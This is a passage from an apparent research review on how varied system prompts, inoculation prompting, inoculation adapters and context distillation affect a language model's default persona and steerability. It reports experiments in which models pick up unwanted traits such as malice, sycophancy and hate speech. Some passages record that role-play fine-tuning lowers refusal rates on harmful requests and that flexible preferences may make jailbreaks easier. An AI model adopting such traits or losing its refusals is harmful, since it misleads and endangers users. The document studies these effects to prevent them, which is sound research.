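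Variety is probably only part of the explanation. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried leaving out one kind of prompt at a time. Removing the unrelated facts or the ordinary assistant prompts made no clear difference, but removing the instructions to do the opposite raised the unwanted trait by 1.5 points on average, and removing the direct order to disregard the inoculation prompt raised it by 2.0. That order was a single fixed text, so here the meaning of a prompt seems to have mattered more than the number of wordings.

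Two further tests measured how much the examples under ordinary and varied prompts influence the default persona. In the first, 90% of the training answers were in capitalised French, with a prompt asking for capitals. The other 10% had different prompts. When those answers were in normally capitalised French, the model scored 61 to 69 out of 100 for French when tested as a helpful assistant. When they were in neither French nor capitals, it scored about 2, the same as before training, even though 90% of the training answers were in French.

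In the second test, the researchers deliberately mixed bad answers in with the clean ones. Replacing 5% of the clean examples (about 60 of some 5,000 training positions) raised the unwanted trait from 22.4 to 29.7, and replacing half raised it to 58.9. By contrast, replacing half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones lowered the trait by only 2.3 points. A few bad examples under the varied prompts can therefore raise the trait substantially, which matters for any developer who can't identify clean examples perfectly.

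### Inoculation without a prompt

A developer can also avoid giving the model any text to tie its behaviour to. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter, the set of extra parameters that LoRA trains. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it and leave it attached while a new adapter learns from examples that show both traits.
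3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait during the second step, so training pushes the new adapter less toward learning it. In one experiment, the training answers were dangerous sports advice translated into French. The frozen adapter had been trained on a different set of conversations, which the researchers had rewritten to be badly misaligned. The finished model was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt, and it used about as much French.

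Adapters also worked in a case where inoculation prompts failed. A safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech when an inoculation prompt asks for it, so the prompt can't elicit that trait. An adapter trained on hate speech can, and using one kept the trait out of the finished model.

The system prompt can stay the same in training and testing, so the absence of an inoculation prompt during testing can't explain this suppression. This is good evidence that something other than conditionalization on wording contributes to it. But on average across nine setups, the basic version of the method kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting did, so removing the prompt doesn't remove the side effects. Versions that let the model turn down the frozen adapter kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The averages have wide margins of error, and Riché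 and colleagues don't claim to know how large the advantage over prompts is.

They also tried frozen adapters unrelated to the unwanted trait. An adapter filled with random numbers had no effect. One trained on a different trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour in several setups, though by less than the adapter trained on the unwanted trait. The model may have tied what it learned to the presence of that adapter, much as it can to a fixed sentence. Still, the trait returned under a related prompt in far fewer cases after training with the adapters than after training with prompts.

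### Many wordings are not many personas

When the training answers stay the same, more varied prompts generally make what a model learns less dependent on any one prompt. This applies equally to malice, sycophancy and the use of French. It supports the prediction that training on varied contexts with a common target makes a behaviour more general in the default persona, but it gives no reason to think that variety improves the persona's character.

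Most of these experiments used a narrow range of prompts, since a thousand requests for playful answers all describe much the same character. Training one behaviour under very different roles could make it spread further than rephrasing does, as in the extended toy model. The behaviour could also spread less evenly, if a model ties some habits to the role in which it learned them. Stratified inoculation prompting comes closer to this variety, but its unrelated facts and reversed instructions are still not a set of different roles.

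Riché and Warncke warn that a model can rely on the meaning that varied prompts share, though probably less strongly than on a fixed wording. A model can also rely on formatting, because chat software puts the same special marker tokens around every system prompt, however much the prompts vary. A model trained under thousands of different system prompts may therefore still show less of what it learned when there is no system prompt, which is how researchers usually measure the default persona.

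## Training on thousands of different system messages

If each training context calls for a different kind of reply, the model has to use the context to determine how to reply. A thousand rewordings of one request don't require this, because they all call for the same kind of reply. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an early, large experiment with contexts that call for different replies. They suspected that open-weight models adapted poorly to new system messages (also called system prompts) because developers had trained them with one stock message, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

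They built their training data in four steps:

1. They collected 65,653 user requests from existing datasets, leaving out requests that already gave the model a role.
2. They wrote 107 short descriptions of what someone might want from a response, such as brevity, humour or expert detail, under four headings: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness.
3. Using these as examples, GPT-4 Turbo invented three sets of preferences for each request, with one preference under each heading.
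4. GPT-4 Turbo turned each set into a system message about a paragraph long, then wrote a response to the request that followed the message.

This produced about 197,000 examples, nearly all with a different system message. Lee and colleagues did supervised fine-tuning on the pretrained model Mistral 7B v0.2 with four passes through these examples, and called the result Janus.

The targets differed less than one might expect from thousands of system messages. Every message included a preference about harmlessness, and a safety classifier passed 99.2% of the examples, so harmless behaviour stayed close to a common target while style varied from message to message. In the toy model, opposing targets cancel in the shared part, but whatever the messages have in common can still change the default.

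### Following unseen messages

The main test paired each of 315 new requests with three new system messages, and 921 pairs remained after quality checks. One request asked whether opening the curtains had caused sunlight to fill the room. When the system message called for plain logic, Janus explained which event led to the other. When the message made it a physics tutor, Janus discussed how light travels.

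Human evaluators rated Janus's responses at least as good as those of Mistral 7B Instruct, the developer's own chat version, in 75.2% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 66.4%. On a scale of 1 to 5, an automatic judge gave Janus 4.17, Mistral Instruct 3.93 and GPT-4 Turbo 4.35.

The new messages were similar in kind to the training messages, though, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both sets under the same four headings. It also wrote the reference answers and acted as the automatic judge, so the scores may partly reflect resemblance to GPT-4 Turbo. Annotators found that 23.7% of its reference answers dealt with the request but did not follow the system message. A similar share of the training responses may have had the same fault.

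Lee and colleagues also trained versions with different messages and responses. The last column shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness.

| System messages in training | Responses in training | Score with unseen messages | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Stock messages | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for the varied messages | 4.01 | 7.61 |
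| Varied | Written for the varied messages | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The last two versions trained on the same kind of responses, but only the last was also given the system messages behind them. The responses alone added 0.13 points over the first version, and including the messages added another 0.16. Nearly half of the total improvement therefore probably came from a change in how the model answers generally.

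To test the effect of variety, the researchers trained with one, two or three system messages per request. The average score rose from 4.14 with one message to 4.17 with three. The number of training examples also tripled, so this small gain may have come from the extra data. Even the smallest set contained about 66,000 messages, so the comparison doesn't show how training on ten contexts differs from training on a thousand.

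### Janus without a system message

When Lee and colleagues removed the system messages from the main test, Janus's score fell only slightly, while Mistral Instruct's fell substantially. They interpreted this as robustness, but the judge was still grading responses against the preferences in the removed messages. The small drop could therefore also mean that Janus had learned to follow the most common preferences by default, or that the score largely measured general quality.

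Janus also did well on helpfulness benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge preferred its responses to GPT-4 Turbo's 26.9% of the time after a correction for length, compared with 17.1% for Mistral Instruct and 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Evidently, a model trained on differing preferences can still answer well when the prompt doesn't state one. But these benchmarks measure the quality of answers, so they don't show whether the model writes in a consistent voice.

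Janus did well on harmlessness, but the tests were narrow. Lee and colleagues had Janus and Mistral Instruct continue each of 10,000 openings 25 times. Janus produced at least one toxic continuation for 6% of the openings, compared with 11% for Mistral Instruct. The two models scored almost the same on a test of social stereotypes. Neither test used a system message that asked for harmful output, which is when a highly steerable model would be most at risk. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that flexible preferences may make a model easier to jailbreak.

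They came closest to measuring a loose default with multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality, comparing the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible answers. Mistral Instruct concentrated its probability on a few answers, while Janus stayed much closer to the spread of the pretrained model and of human respondents, which fits a looser default. But Mistral Instruct had different training data throughout, and they didn't include the stock-message version of Janus, which would have been the right control.

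### PersonaFactory and the user's own style

A context can also suggest how the model should reply without stating it. A user who types in lower case with emoji gives the model some evidence about what kind of reply would suit them. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) built training data around such cues. The researchers generated about 743,000 fictional users and had language models rewrite the user's side of existing conversations in those users' styles. A model then wrote new assistant replies while seeing a description of the user. The researchers left that description out of the training examples, so a model trained on them can only learn to adapt from the user's messages.

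In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three versions of 100,000 conversations. The user messages were the same in all three, but the model writing the replies saw either no description of the user, a description, or a description plus instructions for a particular assistant style. To test the fine-tuned models, the researchers rewrote each of 300 requests in the voices of 12 users. The correlations below measure how closely the formality and emoji use of the replies tracked those of the request across its 12 rewrites.

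| Model | Formality | Emoji | Median reply length, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.12 | 426 |
| Trained on replies written without a description | 0.51 | 0.40 | 497 |
| Trained on replies written with a user description | 0.37 | 0.40 | 195 |
| Trained on replies written with both | 0.43 | 0.49 | 210 |

All three trained models followed the user's style more closely than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Surprisingly, the model that tracked formality best was trained on replies from a model that saw no user description, so the styled messages alone were apparently enough. The user descriptions mainly made replies shorter and more varied, and a judge preferred such replies to the first version's 57% of the time. Correcting for length lowered this to 48.8%, so the judge may have preferred them for being shorter.

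Each version had only one training run, and a single judge made the preference comparisons, although the correlations did not depend on that judge. Meta's instruction-tuned model also had entirely different post-training from the others. Doan and colleagues treat that comparison as context and rely on a better-controlled one. In it, they trained Apertus-v1.5-8B on either the original or the restyled conversations, with three seeds. The correlation for formality was 0.378 with the original data and 0.463 with the restyled data, and emoji mirroring rose from 0.125 to 0.392. The content of replies was equally stable across user styles in both models.

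Varied contexts helped only when paired with replies that suited them. When the researchers restyled the user messages but kept the original assistant replies, the model's score for following precise instructions fell by 3.8 points. None of these experiments tested the model's character without cues about the user.

### Steerability after ordinary post-training

If training on many contexts makes a model more steerable, ordinary post-training towards one helpful assistant might make it less steerable. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tested this in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) with tasks that require a model to set aside its usual answer. In one task, the model sees several of a person's survey answers and predicts the next. Across 76 comparisons, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their pretrained versions in 35 and more accurate in 7. They were not generally less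 accurate on tasks with one correct answer.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for the examples in a prompt to override. They instead fine-tuned pretrained models on tasks from a collection of more than 90, covering individual opinions, poems and random draws of numbers, among other things. Each training sequence described a task and gave several examples, and the model learned to predict the outputs. On new multiple-choice tasks, the fine-tuned models' predictions were usually better calibrated than the pretrained models', but their accuracy was mostly similar.

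This training also spread out the models' answers when they saw no examples. On a personality questionnaire, the instruction-tuned Gemma model's answers had a divergence of 0.347 from the target distribution (zero is a perfect match). The divergence was 0.126 for the pretrained model and 0.083 for the model with spectrum tuning.

Steerability and a weak default don't necessarily go together, since one of the paper's ablations changed the spread of models' answers without changing their measured steerability. Sorensen and colleagues trained models on 3,900 sequences of either varied tasks or tasks with a single correct answer. Both sets gave the same average loss on multiple-choice steering tasks, but when the models answered without examples, those trained on the varied tasks came closer to the target distributions (an average divergence of 0.086 instead of 0.111).

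A wide spread of questionnaire answers is also weak evidence about character. Spectrum tuning teaches a model to predict how a population would answer, and a good prediction should cover a range of answers even if the Assistant's own manner is steady. The researchers replaced the usual chat format with one for descriptions, inputs and outputs, so the tests did not measure the persona an ordinary chat user would meet.

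Post-training can strengthen or weaken a model's response to personas. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers moved. Across seven pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, the average effect after post-training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

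This is compatible with the results from Sorensen and colleagues, because they measured whether a model reached the right answer, while Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly it reacted. A model can overreact, and in the survey comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, the post-trained model in each pair was always more responsive but sometimes matched human answers less well.

### Can a steerable model keep a firm default?

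To conclude that a steerable model has a weak default persona, a researcher would need to show that it also behaves less consistently when nothing in the context calls for a change. The researcher should compare it with a model that had the same amount of training but on less varied system messages.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured models' defaults and steerability separately. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to choose one side, then tested them with a neutral prompt and with instructions to follow either side.

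Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' default, and they then chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also gradually lost the ability to choose the other side when instructed to. In most failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view, and only a small share were refusals.

The researchers then took Llama-3.1 models that had almost entirely lost this ability and trained them to identify the answer that matched a given description, with descriptions of both sides. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The training and test prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. Even so, the result shows that one model can strongly favour an answer by default and reliably give the opposite one on request. The researchers tested only a narrow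 kind of default, a choice between two supplied answers, and trained with only two opposing descriptions per cultural difference.

A method that involves no training can also help a model follow system prompts without changing its default behavior. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) compares the scores a model gives possible next words under the desired system prompt and under a default one, then amplifies the difference. This improved results on an instruction-following test by up to 8.5 points. The model's parameters stay the same, so turning the method off restores exactly the old default.

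Training on roles can still weaken a model's default behaviour. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different character. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, with larger declines in copies trained to play villains. Each copy learned only one role, so training on a variety of roles can't have caused the decline. In a further test with ten roles, adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on risky training examples kept the refusal rate at 92.5%, compared with 76.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Role-playing scores were about the same with both methods, so learning the roles didn't require losing most of those refusals.

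*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing variety. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, with or without randomly chosen persona prompts. When they used reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct final answers. They then tested the models with personas that were not used in training. The stability score below is a model's accuracy on harder problems under its worst persona, divided by its accuracy under its best. The last column shows how consistently the model stayed in character on a separate role-playing test.

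| Training | Persona prompts | Stability of accuracy | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Supervised, original solutions | No | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, original solutions | Yes | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Supervised, solutions rewritten to suit the persona | Yes | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 0.818 | 3.41 |

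In supervised fine-tuning with personas, training on the original solutions taught the model to solve problems the same way in every persona, while training on rewritten solutions improved role-play but made accuracy less stable. Reinforcement learning with personas improved both role-play and the stability of accuracy. The model wrote its own solutions in character, and the reward for a correct answer did not depend on its style. Training on varied contexts can thus make one aspect of behaviour, here accuracy, more uniform while leaving another, here style, free to vary.

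Oh and colleagues compared persona prompts with none, so the effect of the number of prompts, such as ten versus a thousand, remains unknown. Their scores for competence and role-play don't measure the model's character when it has no role. The table shows the extent to which each of the main training studies tests the inference.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Test of the default |
|---|---|---|
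| Lee and colleagues | Number of messages, together with amount of data | Quality of replies and spread of answers |
| Doan and colleagues | Original or restyled conversations | None without user cues |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Varied tasks or tasks with one correct answer | Spread of answers |
| Oh and colleagues | Persona prompts or none | None of character |
| Dierking and colleagues | Training on one side, then on recognising both | Choice between two answers |

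All five studies measured how well models follow or adapt to context. None both varied the number of contexts while holding the data fixed and tested the model's default character, so a link between following more contexts and having a weaker default character is still a conjecture.

### The missing experiment

A small experiment in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) varied the number of personas in the training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. The researchers trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's preferences from its activations, on 2,000 tasks. When all the tasks came from one persona, the probe's predictions for other personas had an average correlation of 0.49 with the model's actual preferences. When the same number of tasks covered four personas, the correlation was 0.71. The added variety improved the probe's predictions,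 but the experiment did not train the language model itself.

A version with fine-tuned models could start with 10,000 requests, each with one fixed reply. The replies would share a habit, such as admitting uncertainty. Researchers would attach 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 system messages to these same examples, using either rewordings of one role or descriptions of very different roles. This makes seven training sets rather than eight, because a single message can't vary. Researchers would train a model on each set for the same number of steps. Grant and colleagues did something similar, but they used at most ten prompts and asked for the same trait in each.

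Contexts that call for different behaviour are harder to compare, because the replies have to change with them. One solution is to write every reply in several manners, chosen in opposite pairs such as brief and detailed or formal and casual. Training could use 2, 4 or 16 manners, with equal numbers of replies from each side of a pair. This would keep the average manner the same, so a shift in the average could not explain a change in the default. Each manner could have one system message or a hundred, which gives six more versions. A control would use the same replies with no system messages, as Lee and colleagues did. All of these replies would again admit uncertainty, so researchers could compare this constant habit with the varying tone. With ten seeds each, these 14 versions would require 140 training runs.

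Testing the default requires care because "no system message" does not mean the same thing in every model. Some chat software inserts a standard message when the developer supplies none. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Zhao and colleagues used to study single prompts, adds nothing, so researchers can test it with no system message at all. They should also test a bland message and an irrelevant one, to detect learned behavior that depends on whether a system message is present.

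The most important comparison is how steerability and consistency each change as the number of manners grows. If models trained on more manners follow new messages better, and their replies without a message stay as consistent as those of a model trained on fewer, then variety has made them more adaptable without making their default less consistent. If those replies vary more, the default has become less consistent, at least in tone. The rate at which the models admit uncertainty would show whether the change also affects a habit that every context rewarded.

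## Context distillation when the contexts are removed

Fine-tuning under thousands of system messages changes the default persona only as a side effect, because the model is rarely or never trained to reply without a system message. Context distillation trains the default persona directly, because the student model never sees the contexts its teacher reads. When those contexts call for conflicting replies to the same request, what the student learns depends partly on how training measures the difference between the two models.

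### Absorbing one prompt

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation and is the source of the fourteen sample conversations that made a pretrained model act as a crude assistant. The model had to process all 4,600 words of these conversations before replying. Fine-tuning on them would avoid this processing, but it has a different effect from prompting. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list makes the model more likely to produce such lists, but doesn't teach it to start with 64.

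To keep the effect of the prompt, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum is over every possible output *y*. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q usually changes it. The teacher was the original model with the conversations in its prompt. The student started as the same model without the conversations in its prompt, and training minimised KL(teacher ‖ student) on text from a large corpus.

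The distilled models wrote less toxic text than the original models, and the larger ones did about as well as prompted models. Human evaluators chose the prompted model over the distilled one about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues speculated that repeated distillation might give a model a "long-term memory or pseudo-identity". They distilled only one context, though, so their models were never trained on conflicting contexts.

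Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to several contexts at once by adding up their losses. They also let the student keep a short prompt. Most of their experiments measured task performance, but one distilled an instruction to write positive text. When the student wrote without the instruction, the average sentiment score of its text was 0.24 before distillation and 0.96 after. Distillation can therefore change a model's default tone, and developers use it as one stage of character training.

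### Letting the student write the replies

In these early versions, the student learned from text that it had not written. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore had the student write the training replies. Each training step works like this:

1. The student reads a request without the context and writes a reply.
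2. The teacher reads the context, the request and the student's reply. At each position in the reply, it computes the probabilities that it would have given to each possible next token.
3. Software computes KL(student ‖ teacher) at each position and averages the results over the reply.
4. An update changes the student's parameters to reduce that average, and the new student writes the next batch of replies.

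With *x* for the request, *c* for the context and *y* for the student's reply, the loss for one reply is

(1/|y|) Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y before t) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y before t) )

The student now comes first inside the KL, whereas Askell and colleagues had put the teacher first.

Ye and colleagues tested this with system prompts for answering medical questions and for classifying harmful posts. On the medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without a prompt and 66.4% with one. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after the older kind of distillation and 76.3% after the new kind. The students may have beaten the prompted model because they had also practised on the training questions. A fixed teacher worked better than one that changed along with the student. For a small Qwen model on the medical task, the scores were 56.8% and 50.0% respectively. These figures measure task accuracy,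 so they can't be used to judge whether the student absorbed a persona.

### Many teachers and one default

Suppose we distil K contexts into a student that receives only the request. For a given request, let Tₖ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives reply *y* under context *k*, and let q(y) be the student's probability of giving that reply. Let wₖ be the share of training that uses context *k*, so the shares add up to 1. We can work out which q is best for each order of the arguments in the KL divergence.

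With the teacher first, define the *mixture* M(y) = Σₖ wₖTₖ(y), which is the weighted average of the teachers. Adding and subtracting log M(y) inside the sum splits the loss into two parts:

Σₖ wₖ KL(Tₖ ‖ q) = Σₖ wₖ KL(Tₖ ‖ M) + KL(M ‖ q)

The first part measures how much the teachers' distributions differ and does not depend on the student. The second part is zero only when q = M, so the best student is the mixture M.

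With the student first, define the *normalised geometric mean* G(y) = (1/Z) Πₖ Tₖ(y)^wₖ. This multiplies the teachers' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its share, and divides by whatever number Z makes the results add up to 1. Then

Σₖ wₖ KL(q ‖ Tₖ) = Σ q(y) [log q(y) − Σₖ wₖ log Tₖ(y)] = KL(q ‖ G) − log Z

Again only one term depends on the student, and it is zero when q = G.

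Statisticians have long used both formulas to combine several experts' opinions. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) proves the two identities in a more general form, and *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes how the resulting distributions differ. Distillation researchers call KL(teacher ‖ student) "forward" and KL(student ‖ teacher) "reverse". Papers in other fields sometimes swap these labels, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does.

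Here is an example with two equally common contexts, one asking for warmth and the other for brevity, and three possible replies.

| | Effusive | Neutral | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher told to be warm | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Teacher told to be brief | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Mixture | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Geometric mean | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.089 for the effusive reply, the same for the curt reply, and √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.19 for the neutral reply. These add up to about 0.369, and dividing each by that total gives the last row.

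The mixture student is effusive about as often as it is curt, and neutral only a fifth of the time. Its default varies from sample to sample, as if one of the missing contexts, chosen at random, were present. The geometric-mean student gives the neutral reply more often than either teacher does, because only that reply has a reasonably high probability under both teachers. Its default reflects what the contexts have in common. The toy model's prediction that a distilled student learns the average of its teachers therefore holds for only one of the two objectives.

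The gap widens as the contexts become more varied. Suppose each of K contexts calls for a different manner of replying. The teacher for each context uses that manner 80% of the time, replies neutrally 19% of the time, and divides the last 1% equally among the other K − 1 manners.

| Number of contexts | Neutral replies, mixture | Neutral replies, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 52% |
| 10 | 19% | 90% |
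| 100 | 19% | 95% |

In this idealised case, adding contexts makes the default behaviour more varied under the mixture and more consistent under the geometric mean. The same hundred contexts could therefore produce either a varied default or a consistent one. Repeating a context only increases that context's share.

The geometric mean also depends on the teachers having something in common. In the two-context example, if each teacher replied in its own manner 98% of the time and gave each of the other two replies 1% of the time, the student would give the neutral reply only about 5% of the time. Shared behavior can also be bad. If every teacher flatters the user, the student will too, under either objective.

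### How real training departs from the calculation

This result applies to an ideal student, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Snell and colleagues tested it on personas. It assumes that the student can represent any distribution, that the request gives no clue to the missing context, and that training reaches the exact minimum. It also treats each reply as a single choice.

The last assumption matters because models write one token at a time. If the teachers write the training replies, an effusive opening is evidence that the warm context was probably present, so the student learns to continue effusively. Each reply can then be consistent in manner, even if the next one is quite different. On-policy training instead compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teachers' at every position of the student's own reply. The ideal target at each position is the geometric mean of the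 teachers' next-token probabilities, which isn't quite the same as the geometric mean over whole replies.

Requests often contain clues about the context. Snell and colleagues trained a student to link each of four tasks to a number, while only the teacher saw the full instructions. They then reassigned the numbers and trained the student again. When each number came with only its own task's kind of input, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. It was evidently working out the task from the input and largely ignoring the number. When they mixed the inputs across numbers, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

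Personas could separate in the same way. If the warm context mostly accompanies personal questions and the brief one mostly coding questions, the student can learn to be warm about personal matters and brief about code. It then has no conflicting behaviors to average, and its default varies by subject. To see what a student does when contexts conflict, researchers would have to pair every context with the same requests.

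A student with limited capacity may also miss the ideal solution. Ye and colleagues argue that a student trained to minimise the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), may spread its probability too widely. A student trained on the reverse, KL(student ‖ teacher), is "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates on replies to which the teacher assigns high probability. If several teachers conflict, a limited student trained this way might therefore settle on one teacher's manner instead of the neutral overlap.

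On-policy training is also limited because the student is trained only on text it generates. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to distil a paragraph telling a small Nemotron model that it was "EdgeRunner AI". After ordinary on-policy distillation, the model never gave that name when asked who it was. The name had never appeared in the replies it generated during training, and this version of the loss scored only the tokens it generated.

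Lazaridis and colleagues then showed the student the paragraph while it wrote half of its practice replies, but hid the paragraph during the update. At their best checkpoints, students trained with the different versions of this method gave the new name in 52% to 67% of answers to direct questions about identity. On-policy distillation of many contexts could run into the same problem. A reply that every context makes more likely still won't become part of the default if the student almost never produces it.

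They also tested which tokens taught the model its new identity. The model gave the new name half the time when trained only on tokens that the paragraph had made more likely, and never when trained only on tokens that it had made less likely or barely affected. But giving the right name is only a small part of having a character. In mathematics, where the hidden context was a worked solution, training only on the tokens that the context had made more likely lowered accuracy on a competition test from 53.1% to at most 39.2%. A method that helps a model learn an identity can thus harm it on tasks, which is a good reason not to infer one kind of result from the other.

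The student can also keep part of the context. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a profile of about 2,000 tokens describing a fictional character, and gave the student a summary of about 100 tokens. The summary identifies the character, so the student doesn't have to average over characters. An unrestricted student would then minimize either order of the KL by copying the teacher for that character.

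On a role-playing test scored from 1 to 5, the model scored 3.37 when Xu and colleagues put the teacher first and 3.38 when they put the student first. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 3.00. Switching between the two orders according to how confident the teacher was at each token raised the score to 3.51, and this method also worked on characters the model had not seen in training. Each figure comes from one training run. These tests measure how well the model plays local personas, not which persona it shows without a summary.

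### When an absorbed context returns

If a student model has fully absorbed a prompt, showing it the prompt again should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, call this property *context invariance*. They tested on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, covering medical questions, harmful-post classification, two puzzle games and mathematics. Restoring the context lowered accuracy in 8 of the 14. On the medical questions, for example, the prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2% before distillation. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it.

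The drop ranged from 0.1 to 18.2 percentage points across the eight cases, and was about 2 points or less in four of them. Wang and colleagues also report *harm*, the share of questions answered correctly without the context that the student gets wrong with it. Harm can be high even when overall accuracy hardly changes, if the context corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. In the games and mathematics tests, the model sampled its answers at random, so some of the measured harm would probably have occurred on a second attempt even with the same context.

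The training objective allows this problem because it compares the teacher's replies only to the student's replies without the context. Training also changes how the student replies with the context, but nothing in the loss controls that change. One possible mechanism is that the prompt's effect is applied twice, once through the new parameters and once through the prompt itself. For example, a persona model that has absorbed an instruction to be warm could start to gush when it is given the instruction again. The experiments don't test this.

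Wang and colleagues' remedy is *No-Context Anchoring*. During each update, software also runs the student with the context on the reply it has just written without it. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between the two sets of predictions:

total loss = distillation loss + β KL( student without context, held fixed ‖ student with context )

Because the first distribution is held fixed, this term changes only the student's predictions with the context. The weight β was 0.5 in most settings. The extra computation is one more pass through the network per training step.

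Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. The share of questions the student got right both with and without the context rose by an average of 5.3 points. The table shows some of the larger effects and two cases where the context still helped after ordinary distillation. Scores are accuracy or win rates in per cent, and an arrow separates the teacher from a smaller student.

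| Model and task | Distilled, no context | Distilled, context restored | Harm | Anchored, context restored | Harm, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B → 1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 61.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B → 1.7B, FrozenLake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

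In the last row, adding the context still raised the win rate by 13 points after ordinary distillation. When the student was anchored to its own weaker replies, it won 74.5% of games without the context, and restoring the context lowered its win rate by more than 4 points. The other exception was Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where harm rose from 7.1% to 7.5%. Every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

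A more obvious remedy would be to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the context. Wang and colleagues tried this with one model, whose accuracy with the context fell sharply early in training. They point out that when the teacher has several plausible ways of answering, the student can learn one with the context and another without it, so that both are close to the teacher but far from each other.

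All of these results concern task accuracy, but the mathematics behind anchoring is more general. A small KL limits how much the probability of any event can change, whether the event is a correct answer or a flattering one. If the average KL between the two sets of replies is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), restoring the context can change that probability by at most 10 percentage points on average. Anchoring could therefore be useful for character too, but it would need to be tested on character.

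Anchoring many contexts could also reduce steerability. The penalty trains the model to reply the same way with or without a particular prompt, which makes sense if the model has already learned that prompt's content. But anchoring a thousand different roles to the default would train the model to ignore those roles, and perhaps to respond less to system prompts in general.

### The test with variable contexts

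Wang and colleagues used a fixed context for each task in their main experiments but varied it in one further test. Qwen3-8B had to identify types of chemical reaction, and a fixed program retrieved helpful information, such as similar examples, for each question. Anchoring reduced harm from 10.8% to 9.3% and raised accuracy with the context from 83.0% to 83.8%. The share of questions answered correctly both ways rose from 77.3% to 79.8%.

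These figures also imply the accuracy without the context, since harm is the share of answers correct without the context that become wrong with it. That accuracy was about 86.7% after ordinary distillation and 88.0% after distillation with anchoring. With anchoring, the model was more accurate both with and without the context, and somewhat more consistent on individual questions. But restoring the context still lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points, about as much as the 3.7 points after ordinary distillation.

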